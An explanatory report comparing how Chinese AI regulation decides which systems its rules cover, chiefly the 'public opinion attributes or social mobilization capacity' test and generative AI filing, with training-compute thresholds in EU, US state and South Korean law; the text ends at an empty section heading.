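# Compute, model size and capability as legal criteria in Chinese AI regulation and scholars' draft AI laws

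## How China makes AI rules, and how a rule decides which systems it covers

China regulates AI through separate rules for particular kinds of service rather than a single AI act. Which systems the binding rules cover depends mostly on what a service does, how many people use it and whether it could sway public opinion. By contrast, the European Union, South Korea and some US states impose extra duties on the largest AI models, which they identify by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Their thresholds are 10^25 or 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP).

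Compute and capability appear in Chinese writing on AI governance, but mainly in documents without legal force. Some are technical frameworks from a standards committee, and others are draft laws that legal scholars wrote on their own initiative.

### Which texts bind

Wang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, sort Chinese legislation into four tiers. The first is the laws of the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, and the second is the regulations of the State Council, the cabinet. The third tier includes both the rules of individual ministries and agencies and local regulations. Jernite, Chen and colleagues note in *China's AI Policies* that local regulations are invalid wherever they contradict national law. The fourth tier is normative documents, the notices and opinions that agencies use to fill in detail. Technical standards exist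 alongside these tiers, and academic drafts are outside the hierarchy.

| Instrument | Who issues it | AI example | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law (法律) | The NPC or its Standing Committee | AI clause of the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026 | Binding; prevails over everything below |
| Administrative regulation (行政法规) | State Council | Regulations on network data security, in force since January 2025 | Binding |
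| Departmental rule (部门规章) | Ministries and agencies, above all the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Interim Measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023 | Binding, within the limits of laws and regulations |
| National standard (国家标准) | The state market regulator and standardization administration | Standard on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025 | Binding if mandatory (as this one is), otherwise voluntary |
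| Technical document | TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity | AI Safety Governance Framework, editions of 2024 and 2025 | None of its own |
| Academic draft | Groups of scholars | Model AI law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, August 2023 | None |

Writing in late 2024, Wang and colleagues found no law or State Council regulation (the top two rows) devoted to AI. The data security regulations apply to AI indirectly, through provisions on personal data, content safety and algorithmic discrimination by large platforms.

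Most of the duties an AI company meets in practice come from government agencies, the most active of which is the CAC, the main regulator of online services. *汉坤专递* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Han Kun, covers seven AI instruments, one of them still a draft. The earliest deal with recommendation algorithms (March 2022), deep synthesis, which is software that generates or alters faces, voices and text (January 2023), and generative AI services (August 2023). Later ones deal with labelling, ethics review and AI companions, and the rules on AI companions have been in force since July 2026. In the firm's summary, the duties depend on a service's influence on the public, its number of users or what it does. The summary mentions no threshold for training compute or model size. It may leave things out, but lawyers advising companies would probably have included a numerical threshold.

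Under the Legislation Law, an agency may not use a departmental rule to impose new duties on companies without a basis in a law or a State Council regulation. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, it may not use one to create a permit. The CAC could probably add a compute threshold to its existing rules on filing, the procedure by which a company submits information about a service and receives a number. But it could not, on its own authority, require a licence to train a large model.

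Standards are harder to classify. A company may ignore a recommended standard without breaking the law, but Wang and colleagues note that following it can give the company a presumption of compliance or favourable evidence in legal proceedings, which they compare to the effect of the EU's harmonised standards. TC260's technical documents don't even have the status of recommended standards. But the same committee drafts the national standards on cybersecurity, so a criterion in one of its frameworks may be an early sign of a later standard, though it may also be dropped from the framework's next edition.

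### Five kinds of trigger

A trigger is the fact about a model, service or company that makes a legal duty apply. A threshold is a trigger that requires something to reach a certain level, whether or not that level is expressed as a number. Lawmakers can choose from roughly five kinds of fact: inputs, capability, use, reach and the company itself.

Inputs are what a developer puts into a model. They include training compute, the training data and (a little loosely) the parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model and whose count is the usual measure of its size. A developer knows all of these roughly in advance, because it has to budget for them. For language models a common estimate is

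C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each piece of text, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model that uses all of its 100 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens comes to about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU figure.

A larger model does not always need more compute, because many recent models activate only a small share of their parameters for each token. A model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, needs about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the same data. It has ten times the parameters of the first model but needs a third of the compute, so the two would rank in opposite order under a size threshold and a compute threshold.

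Chinese law does include a threshold measured in operations, in its catalogue of export-restricted technologies. Han Kun reports that the catalogue's supercomputer entries start at 97 trillion operations. This must mean operations per second, since an ordinary computer would perform 97 trillion operations in total within minutes. The threshold describes hardware and does not measure how much computation a developer uses for training.

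Capability is what a model can do. Testers measure it with benchmark questions, or with trials in which experts try to get the model's help with, for example, a cyberattack. Capability comes closest of the five to what people fear from powerful models, and it is probably the hardest to write into a statute. Nobody knows it for certain until training has produced a model to test. Test results also depend on how hard the testers try, and fine-tuning or better tools can raise a model's capability after release.

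Use means the job a system does or the field it works in, such as medicine or hiring. A regulator can judge it from a description of the product, without measuring anything. The Chinese rules on AI companions work this way. According to Han Kun, they cover services that offer continuing emotional interaction but not ordinary customer-service bots, although the same model could run both. The provider knows the use when it designs the product, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not, since other companies will decide what to build with it.

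Reach concerns a service's audience. Registered users and monthly active users are fairly easy to count, but only after launch, and the numbers keep changing. Chinese rules also include a test of reach that doesn't use numbers, which is whether a service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity" (the public-influence trigger, for short). An official can apply this test before launch by looking at the service's features.

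Finally, a rule can decide coverage by facts about the company, such as its revenue or whether it appears on an official list. These facts are available before any particular model exists. A company criterion spares small firms, but it misses a small firm with a dangerous model. China's data security regulations put special duties on large platforms, which they define partly by number of users, so they combine company and reach as criteria.

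Other provisions also combine different kinds of criteria. The 2026 measures on ethics review require experts to re-examine highly autonomous decision systems for safety-sensitive settings, a category defined partly by capability and partly by use.

The choice of trigger also determines when the state can step in. An input trigger can apply before training ends, while a trigger based on use or reach usually applies when someone prepares to offer a service, or later. The Interim Measures on generative AI apply from that point, and Han Kun note that they do not cover organisations that only develop models or use them internally. A Chinese company could therefore train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and use it internally for a year without coming under those measures, though it might still face ethics review.

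### Progress towards a national AI law

The legislature could change this, because it can adopt any trigger it likes. In 2023 the State Council's annual legislative plan included a draft AI law that it was preparing to submit to the NPC Standing Committee. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, describes this as a quiet announcement a few months after ChatGPT had caught the public's attention. The 2024 plan listed the draft law again, but the 2025 plan omitted it and included only a general phrase about advancing legislation for the healthy development of AI.

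In October 2025 the Standing Committee instead passed a much smaller measure, an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that added an article on AI and took effect on 1 January 2026. Under this article the state is to support research on AI theory and algorithms, promote the building of training-data resources and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. The article contains no filing duty or threshold, and it treats computing power as infrastructure that the country needs more of. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Institute of Law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called the new provisions a solid legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI in a July 2026 interview that 李 (2026) republished in *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议*. He may be right that they provide a basis for later rules, but the article alone doesn't require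 companies to do anything specific.

Official language became more supportive of AI legislation during 2026, though unevenly. In its March work report, the Standing Committee promised only to strengthen research on legislation in AI and other fields (环球时报 2026, in Chinese). The State Council and the Standing Committee each released a legislative plan on 11 May. *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (法治日报 2026), the Legal Daily article that first printed the interview with Zhi, contains the relevant lines of both. The State Council planned to speed up "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI, along with laws to safeguard data, computing power, algorithms and other shared foundations of the industry. The Standing Committee was more reserved, leaving research and drafting to the bodies concerned, with deliberation to follow as circumstances allowed. Zhi classed this as a preparatory item, which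 means the Standing Committee had set no date for considering a bill.

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning ministry, has since been the most outspoken about an AI law. Its spokesman Jiang Yi promised on 31 July to speed up the legislative process for "the AI law", according to 钛媒体's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*, a news flash from the technology outlet TMTPost. In the same statement, Jiang listed the trillion-parameter open models of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the achievements of the half-year. He treated model size as a sign of national progress and did not suggest that it might bring extra duties. Three weeks later, the Standing Committee's spokesman announced the bills for its next session. 人民日报's *全国人大常委会法工委通报拟审议的法律草案情况* (2026), from the People's Daily, lists ten items, ranging from health insurance to water, but no AI law.

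On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the Commission's department for innovation and high technology, said that China would accelerate "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, according to the Beijing Daily (北京日报) report *国家发展改革委：加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法，明确合规边界* (2026). Wang also promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI, and regular reviews so that the government could update outdated provisions. Developers would have to improve how they disclose risks and report incidents. In the reported remarks, Wang did not say how a law would determine which systems it covers. Regular reviews would suit a compute threshold, which goes out of date quickly, but they would suit a vaguer test equally well.

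A day later, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), from the business magazine Caixin (财新), still described China as having no unified national AI law. As of November 2026, then, China had enacted no comprehensive AI law. Scholars continue to propose their own drafts, most recently a group at Zhejiang University in October.

Zhi presents the delay as deliberate. In the English extracts in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), Zhi argues that rules for single sectors can be more precise because industries differ so much in their risks, while one general law tends towards empty principles. Court cases and local regulations supply experience in the meantime. In the full interview, Zhi says the timing of a national law depends on how well lawmakers understand AI's development, its applications in industry and how the present rules work. These conditions are sensible, but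 they set no deadline, and AI changes so fast that they could justify a long wait.

Zhi also proposes that over the next three to five years China should move its provisions on algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment, where appropriate, from departmental rules to higher-level law. If legislators do that without rewriting the provisions, the existing triggers, including the public-influence test, will become part of the higher-level law too.

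## Training-compute thresholds in EU, US and Korean law

If China's legislature decided to include training compute in a national AI law, it could borrow from several foreign texts. Such a step once looked fairly likely. Heim (2024) wrote in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* that discussions in policy circles suggested China was considering measures like those of the United States and the EU. Heim, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, is one of the main defenders of such thresholds. The foreign laws all treat a very large training run as a reason for government attention, but they differ in what they count and in how far a model's status can be contested once it exceeds the threshold.

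### Counting the operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D for dense models, in which every parameter is active. C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. In mixture-of-experts models, N counts only the active parameters. A company may also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed reached in practice.

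Suppose a company trains a dense model with 120 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. This first and largest stage, pretraining, takes

6 × (1.2 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^13) ≈ 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The initial training run lasts about 25 days on 10,000 chips that peak at 10^15 operations per second and run at 40% of that speed. It takes about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold of 10^25. The company then has the model write 4 trillion tokens of text and trains it further on the best trillion. Writing the text involves only the prediction step, so it takes 2 × (1.2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^12), or about 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The extra training takes another 7.2 × 10^23. The total is now 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

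The model in this example crosses the threshold only because the guidelines require a provider to count the compute spent on synthetic data that isn't public, even on samples it throws away. Without the three trillion rejected tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24. The provider may leave out failed experiments, safety testing and the training of separate reward models, which score a model's answers. It may also leave out the training of a "teacher" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. The guidelines accept estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so an acceptable estimate for this model could fall on either side of the threshold.

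### The EU's two figures

The EU's AI Act imposes some duties on the provider of any general-purpose AI model, meaning roughly one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The provider must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The act sets no compute threshold for this class. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

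This figure is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech passes the test but remains outside the class because it can perform only one task. The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because a recital of the act refers to models with at least a billion parameters, and training a model that size on a large dataset typically takes about that much compute. Size and compute are only loosely related among the Commission's own reference models. One with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold, while another with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

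The higher figure, 10^25, is binding because it is in Article 51 of the act itself. The legal criterion is still capability. A model counts as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act leaves the Commission to set benchmarks for this, and meanwhile presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

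The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Companies allocate compute before a large run starts, so the notice may be due while the model is still in training. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. The Commission's *General FAQ* states that open-source models are not exempt from these duties.

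A provider can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies. It bears the burden of proof and would normally submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is still under way. The European Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at that time, so a model of a given strength has a better chance of rebutting the presumption as the most advanced models improve. In the Commission's view, good safeguards do not take a model with dangerous capabilities out of the class, although they count towards the duty to reduce risk. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments.

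The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII of the act include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the dataset, training compute, the types of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools. They also include the number of registered end users and the model's impact on the EU market, which is presumed to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. These measures of reach are much like criteria in Chinese rules, but European law uses them mainly for models below the compute threshold.

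These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission may change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but in April 2026 it still gave the threshold as 10^25.

### American state laws and the Korean decree

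President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold in force anywhere, according to Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025). It required companies to tell the federal government when they planned to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 when Heim wrote in April 2024, so the order was aimed at future systems. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

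The 10^26 threshold survived in California law. The governor vetoed SB 1047, a first bill with a compute threshold, in 2024, but signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025. The text of SB 53 in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training with the intention of using that much compute.

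California then separates frontier developers by revenue. All of them must publish a short transparency report when they release a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The act therefore covers models that a company uses only internally, which China's Interim Measures on generative AI do not.

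New York and Illinois have since adopted almost the same definitions. New York's original bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model, according to an earlier text from the New York State Senate, but the amended version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, omits that clause. The 2026 amendment also changed the test for large developers from compute to revenue and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026.

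| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Statement filed with the state by large developers | Not required | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |

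All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement is fairly similar to Chinese filing, though the statement mainly gives the company's addresses, owners and contact persons.

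No US federal statute uses a compute threshold, but at least one pending bill would. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, uses the same figure of 10^26. A federal executive order has created a voluntary scheme for frontier models but sets no compute figure (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026).

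South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, imposes safety duties on operators of AI systems whose cumulative training compute exceeds a level set by presidential decree. The decree sets it at 10^26 FLOP and adds conditions about how advanced the technology is and how serious the risk is. An operator whose system meets these criteria must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI system's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. Setting the threshold by decree would suit Chinese practice, since the State Council or a ministry could update the number without going back to the legislature.

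### Compute as a first filter

Heim later revised his essay with Leonie Koessler and also co-wrote the paper by Pistillo and colleagues, so the two best-known defences of compute thresholds share an author. Heim and his co-authors argue that compute is measurable, that companies know it in advance, that it rises with capability, and that only rich companies use much of it. A law can therefore use it to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look.

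Compute is easier to measure than risk because it is a single number that engineers can calculate from a model's design or from hardware records. Heim adds that cloud companies could check a developer's figure against its total usage, without seeing the model or the data. But the figure depends on the rules for calculating it, and Pistillo and colleagues concede that there is no agreed standard and that most published estimates cover only the final pretraining run. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data that is later discarded, while the American state laws don't mention synthetic data. Outsiders also have less information than they used to, because leading developers have largely stopped publishing their training compute. These seem to be only drafting problems, and detailed guidelines can solve most of them.

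The second premise is probably the strongest, because it lets the law require precautions during training, such as protecting the model against theft. But the company knows only the compute budget in advance, and much of a model's ability now comes from what happens after pretraining. Pistillo and colleagues describe fine-tuning and similar enhancements as taking far less compute than pretraining, which was true of earlier models, but by July 2025 xAI was advertising reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" for its model Grok 4. To account for this, the EU and the three states count such training towards the total.

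Training-compute thresholds do not count the compute a model uses when it runs. A model that generates thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers can solve harder problems than the same model answering at once, with no change in its training compute. A developer could also add better tools or run many copies together, and a regulator who looks only at the training figure would not see any of these changes.

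The premise that capability rises with compute rests on scaling laws, the measured pattern that a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as compute, data and parameters grow together. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Pistillo and colleagues recount that arithmetic performance stayed near zero in smaller versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Even if they are right, a regulator may still care whether a model succeeds or fails at a dangerous task.

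Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold to work. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters and was outperformed within a year by the much smaller Llama 3 8B. Llama also took only about a fifth as much compute to train. At six FLOP per parameter per training token, Falcon's 3.5 trillion tokens required about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Llama's 15 trillion required about 7.2 × 10^23.

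Such reversals are routine because algorithms keep improving. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that this progress is equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. If that pace has held since Biden signed his order in October 2023, training is now about 19 times as efficient, and developers could use roughly 5 × 10^24 FLOP to match a model that then took 10^26. The new model would fall below every threshold described here except the Commission's 10^23.

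Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold also covers more models over time. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 today, but cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Whether to lower or raise the threshold depends on its purpose. A legislature worried about a particular ability, such as help with biological weapons, should lower it as algorithms improve, while one that wants to watch only the most advanced developers should raise it. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities suggests the second aim, since it refers to whatever the most advanced models can do at the time. Hooker also favoured thresholds that change with the field, combined with other measures of risk.

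By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model. According to the text in AGORA, the department is to aim for simple tests that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. These aims favour keeping some form of compute test, even if the threshold changes.

Distillation is harder to address by changing the threshold. Heim considers compute difficult to evade because, with a given design and algorithm, a developer who uses less of it gets a weaker model. A distilled model avoids this constraint by learning from a model already trained with more compute. If the 120-billion-parameter model in the earlier example wrote 5 trillion tokens for a student with 8 billion parameters, the student's total under the EU rules would be about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, including the compute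 used to write the text, or a seventh of the threshold. The student would be weaker than its teacher, but perhaps not by much on the tasks it learned. The law would still cover a teacher trained above the threshold, but this helps much less if the student's developer is a different company in another country than if the same company made both models.

A final claim is that compute thresholds spare small firms. Heim assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip costs $1.80 an hour. At that price, and with the chip running at half its peak speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million and one of 10^25 FLOP about $10 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. University groups and most start-ups will stay below the American threshold for now, though prices are falling. The three states nevertheless added a revenue test, so legislators evidently did not think that compute alone identified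 the right firms. Like other company criteria, the revenue test leaves a gap, because a start-up with billions from investors and hardly any sales could train a leading model and carry only the lighter duties. California's legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

All these objections arise because compute is only weakly linked to any particular harm. A hiring system can discriminate, and an image generator can produce fraudulent pictures, with very little compute. Biden's order had to set a separate threshold for biological models, a thousand times lower than the general one, because a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller scale. Heim agrees that compute is the wrong criterion for most harms from AI, and would leave these to rules for particular uses and sectors. Both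 he and Pistillo and colleagues reply that a threshold only selects models for scrutiny and does not measure their risk. Evaluations can then establish which of the selected models are dangerous.

This reply is convincing where the filter catches too many models. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some paperwork and testing, and in the EU it can argue for an exemption. The reply is less convincing where the filter catches too few, because evaluators may never see a model below the threshold. The EU can designate such a model individually, but the American state laws give officials no comparable power. The Korean decree narrows the filter further by adding conditions to the compute threshold.

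## Influence on public opinion as the trigger for filing and security assessment

The most important trigger in Chinese AI rules is a service's effect on the public, not the compute behind its model. A company must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if it offers the public an AI service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity" (具有舆论属性或者社会动员能力). The CAC originally wrote this test for social media, and the wording was nearly five years old when the Interim Measures applied it to chatbots in 2023.

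### A test written for social media

The phrase developed in 2017. The CAC's provisions on comment threads, which came into force that October, covered comment functions on websites, apps and any other platform with "news and public opinion attributes and social mobilization functions". At the end of the month, the CAC issued rules on new technology in online news services. These required officials to set the level of each assessment according to how strongly the technology influenced news and opinion, its capacity for mobilization and the resulting content risks.

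The present wording dates from November 2018, when the CAC issued provisions devoted to security assessment. The new wording dropped "news" and replaced "and" with "or", so a platform no longer needed any connection with news, and either feature was enough to meet the test. Creemers (2018), in *Translation*, translates the same Chinese phrase slightly differently, as "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity".

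Article 2 of the 2018 provisions covers social media such as forums, microblogs, chat groups, short video and live streaming, along with any other service that gives people a channel for expressing opinions or has "the capacity to incite the public to engage in specific activities". The China Media Project, which follows Chinese media policy, understood the provisions to cover services that could affect the news cycle, set the public agenda or support collective action. The catch-all is nearly circular, since it more or less defines services that can mobilize people by their ability to do so. The article sets no minimum number of users, posts or shares.

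A provider must assess its service and submit a report before it launches the service, adds a relevant function, or adopts new technology that greatly changes the service's influence. It must also assess the service and report within 30 working days after a marked rise in users changes the service's influence, harmful content spreads in a way that its safeguards could not easily control, or the local authorities order an assessment in writing.

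The provider may do the assessment itself or hire a specialist firm. The assessment must cover eight subjects, including the provider's staff for checking content, its verification of users' real names, its logs of their activity and its arrangements for helping regulators, police and state security. One of the eight covers measures against "the risk of losing control over social mobilization", and none concerns how capable the underlying technology is.

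The provider then sends its report through a national online platform to the local cyberspace office and the police, who review it on paper. They can order a new assessment, demand explanations or inspect the company on site. If a service poses major risks to national security or public order, provincial authorities bring in experts. If a provider refuses to carry out an assessment, the authorities publish a notice that its service has security risks. Creemers observed that the provisions placed no new limits on what people could post. The provisions made companies inspect themselves more and left them some freedom in how to fix the problems they found.

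### From recommendation feeds to chatbots

Regulators then reused the phrase in successive AI rules. The provisions on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, cover algorithms that generate content, personalise feeds, rank items, filter search results or make dispatch decisions. The final version, translated into English by Toner, Creemers and Webster (*Translation*, 2022), gave the industry ministry and other agencies a role in administering rules that the draft had left to the CAC. All providers must let users switch off personalised recommendations, and none may use a customer's habits to set unreasonable prices. Only providers whose services meet the public-influence trigger must also file their algorithms and assess their security.

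The deep synthesis provisions of January 2023 extended the filing duty to "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service. Han Kun notes that these suppliers must file their algorithms if they meet the same trigger. This is probably the closest any of these rules comes to regulating a model's developer separately from the company that deals with the public. Because the supplier's duty still depends on influence on public opinion, a weak voice-cloning tool may require a filing while a far more powerful model used in a factory does not.

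The Interim Measures on generative AI followed in August 2023. Article 17 requires anyone who provides a generative AI service with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity to carry out a security assessment under existing state rules and file the algorithm under the 2022 provisions.

The Measures do not redefine the phrase for chatbots, and it doesn't fit them very well. A chatbot answers one person at a time, and that person may never show the answer to anyone, whereas a forum shows one person's words to thousands. Officials could reply that a chatbot which gives millions of people similar answers about politics influences opinion more than most forums do, and that users post what chatbots write for them. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither depends on the model's size.

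### Three procedures

Companies now face three procedures of very different weight.

| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI filing | Local registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Providers of recommendation and deep synthesis services that meet the public-influence trigger, and technical supporters of deep synthesis | Providers of generative AI services that meet the trigger | Providers whose application directly calls a model that someone has already filed |
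| Where | National online system | Provincial cyberspace office, then the national CAC | Local cyberspace office |
| When | Within 10 working days of starting the service | Before launch | Set locally |
| Main check | Whether the documents are complete | Safety of training data and of the model's answers | Which filed model the application uses |
| Time limit for the authorities | 30 working days | None in the Interim Measures | None in the Interim Measures |

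Article 24 of the 2022 provisions requires an algorithm filing to include the provider's name, the form of the service, its field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text the public will see. If the documents are complete, the authorities record the algorithm, issue a number and publish the entry. The provider must report later changes within 10 working days and cancel the entry within 20 working days of ending the service. The filing system went online on 1 March 2022, the day the provisions took effect, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022). Ordinary users can look up entries in the system.

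Generative AI filing, which people in the industry often call large-model filing (大模型备案), is much more demanding. A Beijing company that has built a chatbot on its own model, for example, first assesses its training data, model and safeguards against a TC260 safety standard. It then sends the assessment report to the city's cyberspace office, along with its user agreement, data-labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions. The office examines the documents, tries out the model and passes the application to the national CAC. If the CAC accepts it, the company receives a filing number and can launch the chatbot.

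The Interim Measures set no deadline for this review, so its length depends on the officials. In February 2026, Beijing's officials reported that one-to-one guidance for companies had cut the average to two months, according to GMT8 Press' short news item *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

A company that builds on someone else's filed model follows a simpler procedure. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November, explains that local offices register applications that call a filed model directly, through a programming interface or by other means. Once an application is online, its provider must show the model's name and the filing or registration number in a prominent place or on the product page. Most of the work therefore falls on whoever files the underlying model. This somewhat resembles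 the EU's separation of model providers from the companies that build on their models, although model size plays no part in the Chinese arrangement.

The text of the Interim Measures provides rather little basis for the heavier procedure. Article 17 mentions a security assessment and algorithm filing, and *人工智能3.0*, a December 2025 volume by the law firm Zhong Lun, describes the duty in the same way. Han Kun, writing a few months later, describes it as a security assessment followed by generative AI filing or registration, which is closer to what companies now have to do. The CAC appears to have developed the separate filing procedure from the duty to carry out a security assessment.

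By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 applications had completed local registration, according to the CAC's notice. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. Filings rose by 497 in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025, and total registrations more than doubled. Beijing accounted for 325 filings by 28 October, about a quarter of the national total, according to Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

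Some of the filed services use small models. In July 2026 the authorities announced filings for seven services that run on phones, including Apple Intelligence (Sina Tech, *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告*, 2026). Three more followed in September and October. A model that runs on a phone usually has no more than a few billion parameters. A phone assistant like the European Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter reference model could need a filing in China but fall below every compute threshold in the EU, the United States and South Korea.

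### What the Interim Measures leave out

None of the 24 articles in the Interim Measures contains a figure for training compute or parameters. Article 22 defines generative AI technology as models and related technologies that can generate text, images, audio, video or other content, whatever their size. Article 6 mentions computing power, but only to encourage companies to share it and use it more efficiently.

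Article 19 comes closest to an input criterion, because it requires a provider under inspection to explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works. An inspector who also knew the number of parameters could estimate the training compute from the scale of the data, but no answer the provider gives triggers or removes a duty.

Article 2 limits the Measures to services for the public in mainland China. Companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there are exempt, regardless of the model's size. A hospital that uses a model only to summarise its own records does not have to file it under the Measures, and neither does a developer whose chatbot is available only abroad.

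Han Kun also lists news publishing, film production and artistic creation as outside the Measures. The provision itself only gives priority to any separate state rules for those activities, so a film studio that opens an image generator to the public cannot assume that it is exempt.

The CAC's first draft, from April 2023, was stricter. It applied to the development as well as the use of generative AI products for the public, and had no express exemption for research. Article 6 required companies to complete a security assessment and algorithm filing before offering the public any generative AI product, regardless of the product's influence on public opinion. The draft also required generated content to be true and accurate, and gave providers three months to retrain a model after it produced forbidden content.

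The final text requires providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy and drops the three-month deadline. On paper, it also narrows the assessment duty to services that meet the public-influence trigger, presumably as a concession to industry. Neither version used compute or model size, so the drafting shows no sign that the CAC tried such a threshold and abandoned it.

### The promise of graded supervision

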